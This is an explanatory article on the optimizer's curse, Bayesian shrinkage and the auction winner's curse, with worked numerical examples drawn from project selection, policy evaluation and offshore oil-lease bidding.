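# The optimizer's curse and Bayesian shrinkage: when to distrust the highest estimate

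## Choosing by a noisy estimate

When someone compares several options using imperfect estimates and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. This is called the optimizer's curse. The standard correction, Bayesian shrinkage, moves each estimate part of the way back towards the value the chooser would have expected beforehand. Statisticians and decision analysts use shrinkage to improve forecasts, but some writers go further and conclude from the curse that it can be unwise to pick the most extreme option at all.

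Suppose a manager can fund one of ten proposed projects and ranks them by analysts' profit forecasts. The manager cares about each project's true value, which is how good it is by the manager's own standard, here expected profit. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, which named the effect, treat true value as the figure that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would reach. In a passage that Ben-Haim (2019) reprints in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, they contrast a $50,000 consulting study with the millions that it might cost to calculate the true value. The profit a project eventually earns can differ from its true value because it also depends on luck after the decision, so a mine with a true value of $10 million can still lose money.

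The forecast is an estimate, an observed number equal to the true value plus an error. Noise is the random part of the error, and the options have "equal noise" if the noise has the same distribution for all of them. Noise can come from wrong assumptions and arithmetic mistakes, which, as the blogger titotal (2026) points out in *The best cause will disappoint you*, distort a ranking just as chance variation in data does. An estimate is unbiased if, before any selection, its error averages zero for any given true value.

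### Two ways of being right on average

Suppose the firm has unusually good records. Out of every 100 proposals of this kind, 20 have a true value of zero, 60 have a true value of $10 million and 20 have a true value of $20 million. The manager knows this distribution, called the prior, before seeing any forecast. The records also show that, whatever the true value, a quarter of the analysts' forecasts are $10 million too low, half are exactly right and a quarter are $10 million too high.

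The table shows how many of the 100 proposals have each combination of true value and forecast, both in millions of dollars.

| True value | Forecast −10 | Forecast 0 | Forecast 10 | Forecast 20 | Forecast 30 | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 10 | 0 | 15 | 30 | 15 | 0 | **10** |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | **20** |
| Average true value | **0** | **6** | **10** | **14** | **20** | |

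The average forecast in each row equals the true value, so the forecasts are unbiased. However, the average true value in a column does not match the forecast. Of the 25 proposals with a forecast of $20 million, 15 have a true value of $10 million and 10 have a true value of $20 million, so their average true value is $14 million. This average is the posterior mean, the expected true value of an option after combining its estimate with the prior. It applies to every project with a forecast of $20 million, whether or not that forecast is the highest of the ten.

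The gap arises because middling projects are three times as common as excellent ones, so a forecast of $20 million comes more often from a middling project that the analysts overrated than from an excellent one that they rated correctly. Low forecasts, by contrast, are too low on average. Projects with a forecast of zero have an average true value of $6 million.

Estimates are calibrated if the true values of options given the same estimate average out to that estimate. Gelman (2018) distinguishes this from unbiasedness, another way for estimates to be correct on average. Unbiased estimates must average out to the true value for every possible true value, even those that hardly ever occur, and Gelman argues that in some settings this requirement produces terrible estimates.

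The analysts could calibrate their forecasts by reporting the figures in the bottom row: 14 instead of 20, 20 instead of 30, and 6 instead of zero. But the forecasts would then be biased. The 20 excellent projects would receive an average forecast of $14.5 million, well below their true value of $20 million, and their sponsors could fairly complain.

No forecasting rule can be both unbiased and calibrated unless its estimates are always exactly right. Write μ for the true value and V for the estimate. Unbiasedness means that V averages μ for any given μ, and calibration means that μ averages V for any given V. If both hold, the average of μV equals the average of μ² (by unbiasedness) and the average of V² (by calibration). The mean squared error, which is the average of V² − 2μV + μ², is then zero. This proof assumes that μ² and V² have finite averages. Consonni and Veronese (1993), in *Unbiased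 Bayes Estimates and Improper Priors*, give the result for any proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to one) with a finite mean. Noorbaloochi and Meeden (2015), in *Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation*, derive the same conclusion from the expected squared error of the posterior mean.

Anyone who works with imperfect estimates has to decide which property matters, and for the manager it is calibration. Smith and Winkler's reason, which a reader quotes in the comments under Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), is that the chooser knows the estimates when deciding but not the true values. A guarantee about what happens "for a given true value" is therefore of little direct use to the chooser.

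### Believing an estimate and acting on it

Suppose now that one of the manager's ten projects has a forecast of $20 million and the other nine have forecasts of $10 million or less. With these records, the manager should expect $14 million from the project with the highest forecast, 30% less than forecast. The manager should still choose that project, because the best of the others has an expected value of at most $10 million.

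People often confuse these two questions, perhaps because the word "curse" suggests a blunder. Gelman (2026), in a post also called *The optimizer's curse*, attributes the error to the forecast. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate may be making a good decision given the available information, but errs in expecting the option to be worth that much.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, make the separation exact for randomized experiments in which a firm tests several treatments and deploys the best performer. They define three quantities:

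- the winner's estimate minus the winner's own true value;
- the winner's estimate minus the true value of the best treatment;
- regret, which is the true value of the best treatment minus the true value of the one deployed.

Regret equals the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the winner's own true value, minus the amount by which it exceeds the best true value available. Suppose two treatments have true values of 10 and 12, and the experiment estimates them at 15 and 11. The firm deploys the first treatment, whose estimate is 5 above its own true value and 3 above the best true value, so the firm's regret is 2. Lowering both estimates by 5 would make the forecast for the winner exactly right, but the regret would still be 2 because the firm would deploy the same treatment.

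*Valuing Winners* makes the same distinction in its practical advice. Cross-fitting, which picks the winner on one part of the data and measures it on another, gave the least biased forecast of the winner's value in simulations with small true differences between treatments. To keep regret low, Berman and colleagues recommend uncorrected averages whenever the treatments really differ. Uncorrected averages use all the data to find the winner. Splitting the data makes it harder to pick the right one, so a firm that also used cross-fitting to choose treatments could make worse choices.

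### Four decisions that a lowered estimate might change

Managers use forecasts for more than ranking projects. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes how technology companies use the same experiments to decide what to launch, report the size of each effect, and add up a year's effects to guide investment. An overestimate can be harmless in one of these uses but cause harm in another, so it helps to consider four decisions separately.

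1. Which option to take. This changes only if the correction reorders the options. In the table the posterior means rise with the forecasts (0, 6, 10, 14, 20), so the highest forecast keeps its place. The order can change if some forecasts are much noisier than others, since the noisier ones then deserve a larger cut. One commenter on Muehlhauser's essay expected such reversals to be uncommon and thought that the main lesson was to budget for a lower result.

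2. Whether to prefer any of the options to a known alternative. Imagine that the manager could instead lease out the firm's equipment for a certain $16 million. The leading project beats that at its forecast of $20 million and loses to it at its posterior mean of $14 million. The ranking of the ten projects has not moved at all, and yet the right decision is now to fund none of them. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, give a stark case. They simulated the placement of refugees in cities and built the simulation so that no placement policy could do better than random assignment. A standard method of evaluation nevertheless reported employment gains of around 60%. Part of that error is systematic error in the predictive model, which is a different thing from noise, but the danger to the decision is the same: an agency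 could abandon its existing practice for a gain that does not exist.

3. How much to pay or stake. If an outside inventor owns the leading project and asks $17 million for it, a manager who trusts the forecast sees a profit of $3 million where the expected result is a loss of $3 million. The same goes for borrowing against the project or promising its returns to shareholders. Here the size of the correction matters even when the project is plainly the best of the ten.

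4. How much to spend on further search or checking. Return to the lease worth $16 million. At face value the forecast of $20 million settles the matter and a second study looks like a waste. The table gives a 40% chance that the project's true value is $20 million and a 60% chance that it is $10 million. A study that revealed which was the case would let the manager take the project when it is good and the lease when it is not, for an average of $17.6 million, so the study would be worth up to $1.6 million. Without the lease, the same study would be worth nothing. Even at $10 million the leading project would do at least as well as the expected value of any rival, so no finding about it alone could give the manager a reason to switch.

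More accurate estimates do not always lead to better choices. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores higher on a small set of test items. With 16 items, the final version's score exceeded its accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. The larger test sets also led to larger real improvements in classifying questions, but not in solving school mathematics problems.

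### Where the concern arose

Three fields encountered the problem in different ways. AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'* recounts that the oil company Arco once won every lease it bid on at a sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years. Three employees, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, were assigned to prevent a repeat. In 1971 they described what they called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who has most overestimated the prize. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) supported their hypothesis with a formal model. Decision analysts encountered the effect in choices that involved no rival bidders. Smith and Winkler were concerned with executives who grow sceptical of their analysts' recommendations, and they offered Bayesian methods as a "disciplined skepticism".

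The third field studies the effects of optimizing a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people really want. *New paper* (2018), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes "regressional Goodhart", in which selecting for a high proxy score selects both for the goal and for the difference between the proxy and the goal. People most often cite this form of the effect when arguing for restraint. If much of a very high score comes from error, it can seem prudent to practise mild optimization, which means deliberately choosing a less extreme option than the one with the highest score. *Don't over-optimize things*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends restraint on the related ground that people usually understand their purpose imperfectly, so optimizing harder for it need not lead to better results.

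If the manager passed over the project with the $20 million forecast and took one with a $10 million forecast, the smaller project would not disappoint on average, but it would be worth $4 million less than the one passed over.

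## Why the best-looking option disappoints

The optimizer's curse is a theorem, and Ben-Haim sets out the proof in a few lines. The proof assumes only that the estimates are unbiased. The errors can follow any distribution, be larger for some options than others, and depend on one another.

We treat the true values of all the options as fixed, so only the estimates vary by chance. We call the option with the highest true value "best" and the option with the highest estimate "chosen". As before, μ is a true value and V is an estimate.

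1. V(chosen) ≥ V(best), because the chosen option has the highest estimate of all.
2. The average of V(best) is μ(best). Which option is best depends only on the true values, so it stays the same however the noise falls, and an unbiased estimate of a fixed option averages out to its true value.
3. μ(best) ≥ μ(chosen), because no option has a higher true value than the best one.

So the winning estimate is on average at least μ(best), which is at least the average true value of the chosen option. The expected disappointment is the difference between the average winning estimate and that average true value, so it cannot be negative. If another option even occasionally gets a higher estimate than the best one, V(chosen) is sometimes strictly greater than V(best), and the expected disappointment is positive.

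Suppose the manager has to choose between a middling project with a true value of $10 million and an excellent one with a true value of $20 million. As in the firm's records, each forecast is $10 million too low a quarter of the time, $10 million too high a quarter of the time, and right otherwise. The two errors are independent, and the manager takes the excellent project if the forecasts tie. The manager then picks the middling project only when its forecast is too high and the excellent project's is too low, which happens one time in 16. The winning forecast averages $20.625 million, which is more than either project is worth, while the true value of the chosen project averages $19.375 million. The expected disappointment is the difference, $1.25 million, even though the manager makes the right choice 15 times out of 16.

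### Why the errors do not cancel

The chosen forecast is too high on average, even though each forecast has an average error of zero. This can seem contradictory, since the manager always ends up with one of these forecasts. A commenter under Gelman's post *The optimizer's curse* was confused "for a long while" because the effect seemed to violate the tower property of expectations, which is the rule that if you divide cases into groups, the average of the group averages, weighted by group size, equals the overall average.

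The rule holds, but the objection uses the wrong numbers. The groups here are the cases in which the manager chooses the excellent project and the one case in which the manager chooses the middling one, and the chosen project's forecast is too high on average in both groups. The excellent project's forecast averages $20 million over all 16 equally likely cases, but the manager rejects the project in one case, where its forecast is only $10 million. Over the other 15, its forecast averages about $20.67 million, which is $0.67 million too high. In the one case where the manager chooses the middling project, that project's forecast is $10 million too high. Weighting these errors by 15/16 and 1/16 again gives an average error of $1.25 million.

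The commenter reached the same answer. The decision maker has to estimate the expected payoffs from samples, so the choice itself varies with the noise. The objection would be correct if the manager chose by drawing lots, because the expected surprise from a randomly selected option is zero when the estimates are unbiased (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022, *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*). It would also be correct if each estimate were already the posterior mean given all the forecasts, which is why the Bayesian correction works.

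### How large the disappointment is

The calculation is simplest when all n options have the same true value and their estimates have independent, normally distributed noise of equal size. The highest estimate is below a value v only if all n estimates are, so if each is below v with probability F(v), the highest is below v with probability F(v)ⁿ. For noise with a standard deviation of one, the average highest error is the integral of n·v·φ(v)·Φ(v)ⁿ⁻¹ over all v, where φ is the normal density and Φ(v) is the probability that a single error is below v.

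The table gives the results in noise standard deviations, alongside a common approximation, the square root of 2 ln n.

| Number of options | Expected disappointment | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) explains how to compute the average distance between the highest and lowest of n normal values. By symmetry, the expected maximum is half that distance above the mean, which gives the figures for 30 and 100 options.

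If the noise in the forecasts has a standard deviation of $5 million, the highest forecast among ten equally good projects will be $7.7 million too high on average. The first few options add the most to this error. Going from one option to ten adds 1.54 standard deviations, while going from 10,000 to a million adds only about one.

The square root of 2 ln n describes this slow growth correctly for very large n, but it overstates the effect in ordinary decisions. For three options it gives 1.48, while the correct figure is 0.85. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, recommend abandoning it unless n is "fantastically large". They found that a much better approximation is the value that a single normal error exceeds with probability 0.56/n. For 50 options this gives 2.28 and the square root gives 2.80, while the correct figure is 2.25.

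### When some options really are better

Disappointment is largest when all the options have the same true value, but then it doesn't matter which one is chosen. In most decisions, some options are better than others. As the true values get further apart, the best option more often has the highest estimate, and the disappointment shrinks.

Smith and Winkler (2006) simulated three options whose true values lie a fixed distance apart, with a noise standard deviation of one. An error in the simulation made their figures for expected disappointment wrong, and they published corrected figures in 2007. The original table still circulates, for instance in Ben-Haim's lecture notes, so the table below shows selected figures from both versions.

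| Separation of true values | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | **0.85** | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | **0.78** | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | **0.54** | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | **0.32** | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | **0.21** | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | **0.07** | 98% |

Much of the disappointment can remain even when the options really differ. At a separation of 1.0, the chooser finds the best option almost three times out of four, but after the correction, almost two thirds of the original disappointment remains. The printed figure suggested about a quarter. The separation has to reach about twice the noise before the disappointment falls to a quarter of its full size.

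### Errors that the options share

The figures so far apply when errors are independent, but estimates of competing options often share assumptions. In the passage that Ben-Haim reprints, Smith and Winkler describe a company comparing several ways to develop an oil field. The estimated value of every plan depends on the same estimate of how much oil the field contains, so if that estimate is too high, every plan looks better than it is.

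They illustrate the effect with two equally good options. Analysts are equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each one by a fixed amount, say $5 million. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winning estimate is on average $2.5 million too high. If the errors always go in the same direction, the winning estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so the expected disappointment is zero. If they always go in opposite directions, one option always looks $5 million better than it is, and the manager always picks it.

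If the errors are normal with the same standard deviation, and every pair has the same positive correlation ρ, each error can be split into a part shared by all the options and a part specific to one. The shared part raises or lowers every estimate equally, so it doesn't affect which option ranks highest, and it averages zero. Only the specific part contributes to the expected disappointment, and its standard deviation is √(1 − ρ) times that of the whole error. With ten options, a correlation of 0.75 therefore halves the expected disappointment from 1.54 to 0.77 standard deviations.

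This protection covers only choices among options that share the error. If the oil company is also deciding whether to develop the field at all, one option is to leave the oil in the ground, and the value of that option does not depend on the estimate of how much oil there is. The company will tend to develop the field when that estimate is too high, so the shared error does cause disappointment here.

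### Many small choices added together

The problem persists even when an organization makes many decisions and cares only about the total. Rogard, Gelman and Lu (2007) show why in *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*. In their example, a country has two methods of teaching mathematics, and which one works better varies by school district. Researchers test both methods on a sample of pupils in every district. They want to pick the better method for each district and predict the national average score if every district used its better method.

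If the researchers picked a method at random in each district, the average of the estimates for the chosen methods would be an unbiased forecast of the national score. Picking the method with the higher estimate makes the forecast too high on average. The higher of two estimates equals their average plus half the absolute difference between them. Errors in the average cancel over many districts, but errors in the difference do not, because the absolute difference is positive whichever method has the higher estimate. If the two methods are equally good in a district, any difference between their estimates appears as an improvement.

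Suppose both methods would produce an average score of 500 in every district, and each estimate has a noise standard deviation of 10. The higher of the two estimates in each district will average about 505.6, and so will the national forecast, whether the country has 20 districts or 2,000. Adding districts makes the forecast more precise but doesn't reduce this 5.6-point error. Testing four times as many pupils in each district would halve both the noise and the error.

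Rogard and colleagues compared the forecast with the score the country would get if every district used its better method. In practice, the shortfall is larger when some districts pick the worse method by mistake.

### From capital budgeting to the optimizer's curse

Businesses noticed signs of the effect before anyone named it. Smith and Winkler's *The optimizer's curse* cites a 1974 note by K. C. Brown on the "apparent bias" of revenue estimates for capital investment projects. A company can compare forecasts with results only for the projects it funded. Those forecasts can look inflated even if the forecasts for all the proposals, including the rejected ones, were right on average.

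In 1984 J. Richard Harrison and James March described the effect more generally. They defined postdecision surprise as what a decision eventually yields minus what the decision maker expected, so a disappointment is a negative surprise. Any single surprise includes luck as well as errors in the estimate, but luck cancels over many decisions, and the average surprise approaches the expected disappointment with its sign reversed.

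Harrison and March concluded that ordinary decision-making has a structural bias towards disappointment, as Levitt and March (1988) report in *Organizational Learning*. The bias arises even when nobody has been careless or dishonest. It affects how organizations learn, because they tend to repeat what they regard as successful and drop what they regard as a failure. Levitt and March add that individuals often escape the disappointment by reinterpreting their goals or the results until the decision looks like a success. A tightly knit organization with stable leadership can do the same. In other organizations, some people opposed the decision from the start, and new leaders tend to judge their predecessors' results harshly, so organizations usually take a more negative or more mixed view of outcomes than individuals do. An organization could therefore regard a sensible policy as a failure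 merely because it fell short of the forecast that got it chosen.

Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, concluded that when valuations are noisy, a firm should reject any innovation that does not look substantially better than its present methods, if it would rather keep those methods than adopt an innovation at random. The more successful the firm already is, the better an innovation should look before the firm adopts it.

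In 2006, Smith and Winkler argued that decision analysts and management scientists did not understand the effect well. Rogard, Gelman and colleagues had submitted their paper in October 2003, but it appeared only in 2007. In his post *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman says that the two teams worked independently and treats their results as two cases of one principle. Smith and Winkler studied one choice among many options, while his team studied many choices between two options. He reports that other researchers have cited his team's paper only three times in about 20 years, and suspects that its dry title may be one reason.

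### Optimism or selection?

Real projects may also fall short of their forecasts because promoters exaggerate to win approval or planners are too hopeful. These are systematic biases, which would distort a forecast even if there were only one option. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö separate these biases from the effect of selection by asking how much disappointment would remain after correcting for them. If the estimates for four equally good options are each 0.5 noise standard deviations too high on average, the expected disappointment is 1.53 standard deviations, of which 0.5 comes from the bias and 1.03 from the selection.

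Vilkkumaa and Liesiö applied this idea to 5,610 decisions about transport infrastructure projects between 2000 and 2014, each with between one and 33 alternatives. In total, the chosen projects cost $2.77 billion more than estimated. They attribute about 24% of this overrun to systematic bias, which leaves about three quarters to be explained by selection. If they are right, training planners to be less optimistic, or penalizing them for low estimates, would remove only a minor part of the overrun.

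Dividing errors in cost estimates between optimism and selection depends on a statistical model, since nobody knows what the rejected projects would have cost. Simply comparing estimated with actual costs for the chosen projects is worse, because it tends to make analysts blame optimism for errors that selection produced.

### A large gain where none was possible

Software can make thousands of selections at once, as in the refugee study by Bastani and colleagues. Resettlement agencies decide where to send newly arrived refugees, and researchers have proposed algorithms that match each person to the place where a model predicts the best chance of a job. In published evaluations, the estimated improvement in employment ranges from 22% to 75%.

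To test that kind of evaluation, Bastani and colleagues modelled their simulation on the American system, with 43 locations. A simulated refugee's chance of finding work was the average of two numbers, one depending only on the person and the other only on the place. Nobody was especially suited to any particular place, so once every location was full, swapping two people changed who was likely to find work but not the expected number who would. They trained predictive models on 33,000 past placements, used the models to place 1,000 new refugees, and then used the same models to predict how well those placements would work.

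The false gain of around 60% came from boosted decision trees, the type of model behind one of the published results. Two other types of model gave smaller false gains, but Bastani and colleagues warn against treating them as safer, because the models ranked differently in other versions of the simulation. The cause is similar to the one in the school districts. For each refugee, the algorithm tends to choose places where the model's prediction is too high, so the errors do not cancel out over 1,000 refugees.

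A common precaution is to split the data, as in cross-fitting, and train separate models for choosing the placements and for evaluating them. This works if the errors are pure noise, because new data have new errors, but it can fail if the model is systematically wrong. Bastani and colleagues give an example without noise. Suppose the benefit of a treatment rises in a straight line from zero to 100 as the dose goes from 0 to 0.99, then drops back to zero at a dose of 1. An analyst with unlimited data on doses between 0 and 1 fits a straight line through the origin. The line is close to the truth at almost every dose, but it is highest at a dose of 1, so the analyst chooses that dose and expects a benefit of 99.5 when the real benefit is zero. A second set of data would give the same line. The proof of the optimizer's curse does not cover this case, because the estimates are biased before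 any selection.

Analysts can evaluate placements without a predictive model by looking only at past refugees who happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them, and giving more weight to those whose placement was less likely. This estimate is unbiased if past placements were random with known probabilities. But with 43 locations, few refugees match, and in the simulation the results were too noisy to be much use.

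Bastani and colleagues also searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that used data to design a better policy and reported the expected improvement. Of the 55 papers they found, 53 used a predictive model to evaluate the policy, and 35 of those used exactly the same model to choose it.

Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves the real refugee algorithms fail. They sent their criticism to the teams that developed the algorithms before publishing it, and one team responded in 2026 with new estimates of its algorithm's gains that do not depend on a predictive model.

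## Auctions, where winning is itself bad news

The winner's curse is the auction counterpart of the optimizer's curse. Several bidders estimate the value of one prize, and the winner tends to be the one who overestimated it most. Bidders need a larger correction than a lone chooser because they cannot see the other estimates.

The standard example is a lease that gives an oil company the right to drill on a tract of seabed. The oil is worth roughly the same to whichever company extracts it, so economists call the sale a common-value auction. In a private-value auction, each bidder knows what the prize is worth to them, like someone buying a painting purely to enjoy at home. When the American government sells offshore leases, each company submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. Companies can survey the seabed beforehand but cannot drill, and they often interpret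 the surveys very differently.

*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes an argument that Capen, Clapp and Campbell made in 1971. Even if oil companies' estimates of a tract's value are right on average, some will be far too high and others far too low. Companies usually bid less than they think a tract is worth, but those with high estimates still tend to bid more than those with low ones, so the winner is likely to have overestimated. The three engineers thought this could explain why, since 1950, drilling in the Gulf of Mexico had paid the industry less than "the local credit union".

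Suppose five companies bid for a tract that is worth $100 million before subtracting the price of the lease. Their estimates are unbiased, with independent normal noise that has a standard deviation of $20 million. The highest of five such estimates is too high by 1.16 standard deviations on average, so it averages about $123 million. If every company bids 10% less than its estimate, the winning bid averages $111 million and the winner loses $11 million on average. The companies have to bid 19% below their estimates to break even. With ten companies, they have to bid about 24% below.

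Thaler distinguishes two versions of the curse. In the first, the winner pays more than the tract is worth. In the second, the tract is worth less than the winner's estimate, so the winner may make a profit and still be disappointed. If the five companies bid 25% below their estimates, a winner that takes its own estimate at face value expects a profit of $31 million but makes about $8 million on average.

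### What a bidder learns by winning

In an auction, shrinking the estimate towards a prior does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the manager's records describe oil tracts instead of projects, and five companies each obtain a separate forecast for the same tract. The company with the highest forecast wins, and the seller breaks ties by lot.

As before, a forecast of $20 million means a 60% chance that the true value is $10 million and a 40% chance that it is $20 million, for an average of $14 million. But a company with this forecast is much more likely to win if the true value is $10 million. In that case, no rival can have a forecast above $20 million, and the company wins 61% of the time. If the true value is $20 million, each rival has a one in four chance of forecasting $30 million, and the company wins only 9% of the time. Most of the tracts it wins with this forecast are therefore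 worth $10 million, and their average value is $10.9 million.

The correction grows with the number of bidders:

| Number of bidders | Average value of a tract won with a forecast of $20 million |
|---|---|
| 1 | $14.0 million |
| 2 | $12.8 million |
| 5 | $10.9 million |
| 10 | $10.2 million |

If all five companies bid their posterior means, a company that wins with a bid of $14 million loses about $3 million on average, even though its forecast was calibrated before the auction. To avoid this, a bidder should work out what the tract would be worth if its own estimate were the highest, and bid no more than that. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, whom Thaler quotes, said that someone who wins against 50 others should feel "ill."

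The manager choosing among ten projects does not need this second correction. The manager has seen all ten forecasts before choosing, so choosing a project reveals nothing new about it, and the other nine forecasts concern different projects. In the auction, the rivals' forecasts concern the same tract, and the winner learns that they were lower only after winning.

Bidders who share their information are in the same position as the manager. In *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse*, Hendricks, Porter and Tan (2003) studied groups of oil companies that agreed to bid together, which was legal for all companies until late 1975. If every bidder joins the group and reveals its estimate, the group avoids the winner's curse because it can judge the tract on all the evidence before buying it.

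### How far to shade a bid

Bidding less than one's estimate is called shading. Bidders shade even in private-value auctions, since someone who pays the full value of a prize gains nothing by winning it. In a common-value auction, they have to shade both to leave room for profit and because winning suggests that their estimate was too high.

Thaler explains that a company facing more rivals has to bid more aggressively to win, but if it does win, it is more likely to have overestimated the tract, which is a reason to bid less. The economist John Kagel told AAPG Explorer that companies in petroleum auctions should bid a little further below their estimates once there are more than two or three bidders. He also pointed out that if every company takes the same percentage off its estimate, the company with the highest estimate still wins. The discount only lowers the price that company pays.

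The discounts can be very large. In an interview with AAPG Explorer, Capen described bidding about 30% of the estimated value, depending on the competition and the uncertainty. Real oil estimates can be much noisier than those in the five-company example. Capen and his colleagues found that, among serious competitors, the highest bid was commonly five to ten times the lowest, and sometimes 100 times.

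### Large gaps between bids

The best-known figures come from a sale of drilling rights on Alaska's North Slope in September 1969. The Alaska Department of Natural Resources' *Summary of All Lease Sale Results* records that the state sold 164 tracts for $900,041,605. According to the 1971 paper, the second-highest bids totaled only $370 million. The winning bid was at least twice the second-highest on 77% of the tracts and at least four times as high on 26%.

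The winners paid $530 million more than they needed to beat their rivals, but they could not have known this when they bid. The gap mainly reflects how much the bidders disagreed, and it is weak evidence of whether the winning bids were too high. If every company had bid half as much, the winners would have paid $450 million against second-highest bids of $185 million. The ratio would be the same, but the leases would have been much better bargains. Thaler also accepts that the Alaskan figures do not prove anyone behaved irrationally.

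Large gaps between the top two bids also occur when the winners make money. *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) studied 1,260 tracts in the Gulf of Mexico that received bids between 1954 and 1970. The second-highest bid averaged about 56% of the highest, yet the winners made an average profit of $4.3 million per tract in 1982 dollars, before the costs of surveying and preparing bids. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter attribute the gaps mostly to differences in the companies' information about how much oil was there, because drilling costs varied too little to explain them.

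### What the offshore leases earned

To find out whether bidders overpaid, Mead, Sorensen and colleagues compared the bids on 1,223 leases that the government issued in the Gulf between 1954 and 1969 with what the tracts later produced (*Additional Studies of Competition and Performance in OCS Oil and Gas Sales*, 1980). They estimated that the leases returned 9.02% a year after tax, against 11.52% for American manufacturing. Leases with a single bidder returned 11.07%, and those with five or more returned 7.76%.

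The winner's curse would produce this pattern, and Mead and colleagues concluded that companies had consistently overestimated "wildcat" tracts, which lie in areas where nobody has drilled. But their main conclusion was that competition for leases was effective. Competition can lower returns as the number of bidders rises, even if everyone estimates correctly. They also warned that the comparison with manufacturing was rough, because the manufacturing figures came from company accounts and measured returns differently.

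The results depend heavily on assumptions about interest rates and oil prices. In a later analysis that Thaler describes, Mead and two colleagues used a discount rate of 12.5% and calculated an average loss of $192,128 per lease, with only 22% of the leases profitable. *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions* (Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau, 1987) used a discount rate of 5% after inflation and assumed that companies had expected oil prices to stay constant. On these assumptions, wildcat leases made a total profit of $1.28 billion in 1972 dollars, again leaving out the cost of surveys.

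Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau also compared the tracts each company won with all the tracts it bid on. Shell would have made an average of $5.09 million per tract if it had won every tract it bid on at the price it offered, but it made $3.25 million per tract on those it actually won. Shell still made a profit, but it tended to win the less profitable tracts, as the theory predicts. Texaco would have lost $1.18 million per tract even if it had won everything it bid on, so its losses came from systematic overestimation as well as selection.

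They then calculated what would have happened if each bidder had raised or lowered all its bids by the same percentage while its rivals' bids stayed the same. Of the 18 companies and groups they examined, 12 would have made more money by bidding less. Texaco would have done best by bidding 15% of what it actually bid. The calculations use hindsight, and for some companies the result depended on one or two tracts, but the calculations suggest that several bidders did not shade their bids enough.

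On average, companies lost money on wildcat tracts with seven or more bidders. They may have failed to allow for the winner's curse, but Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau offered another explanation. Companies did not know how many rivals would bid on each tract. Even if they allowed correctly for the usual number, they would bid too much on tracts that turned out unusually popular and too little on the others. Sensible bidding would then look careless when the tracts were sorted afterwards by number of bids.

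Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003) dealt with this by counting potential bidders, meaning large companies that had shown an interest in the surrounding area. For bids of a given size, they compared the average value of all tracts that received such a bid with the average value of the tracts that companies won with one. The tracts they won were worth less, by an average of $2.73 million where there were six or fewer potential bidders and $6.13 million where there were more.

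Most of the large companies seem to have allowed for this. On average they bid less than the value of the tracts they won, and they made about the same profit per tract whether there were many potential bidders or few. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter also tested a model in which companies ignore what they would learn from winning, and the data did not fit it. But Texaco again bid too much, and on tracts with fewer potential bidders, companies that made large bids tended to overestimate the value.

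### Coin jars and cash auctions

Experimenters can set the value of the prize, so they can measure the winner's loss without waiting decades to learn what an oil field was worth. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, auctioned jars of coins and paper clips to business students in Boston, who did not know that each jar was worth $8. Thaler reports that the average estimate across the 48 auctions was $5.13. The winning bid averaged $10.01, so the winners lost $2.01 on average, even though the students as a group had underestimated the jars.

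The students had no practice and no feedback between auctions, and a few wildly high bids raised the average. Kagel (2003), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, describes later experiments that he and Dan Levin designed to meet these objections. In each round the experimenters drew a value at random from a wide range and gave each bidder a private estimate that could be too high or too low by up to a known amount, ε, with all errors within these limits equally likely. After each round the bidders saw the true value and all the bids and estimates.

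In this design, a bidder's estimate is already calibrated, except near the ends of the range, so ordinary shrinkage would barely change it. But the highest of n estimates exceeds the prize's value by an average of ε(n − 1)/(n + 1). If ε is $12, the bidder should subtract $7.20 from the estimate with four bidders and $9 with seven, plus something more to make a profit.

The table compares the bidders' average profits with the profits predicted if every bidder responded as well as possible to the others. The last column shows how often the winning bid was higher than the expected value of the prize for someone with the highest estimate.

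| Bidders | Average profit | Predicted profit | Winning bids that were too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced, first nine auctions | −$2.57 | $1.90 | 82% |
| Some experience, groups of 3–4 | $4.32 | $7.48 | 19% |
| Some experience, groups of 6–7 | −$0.54 | $4.82 | 54% |

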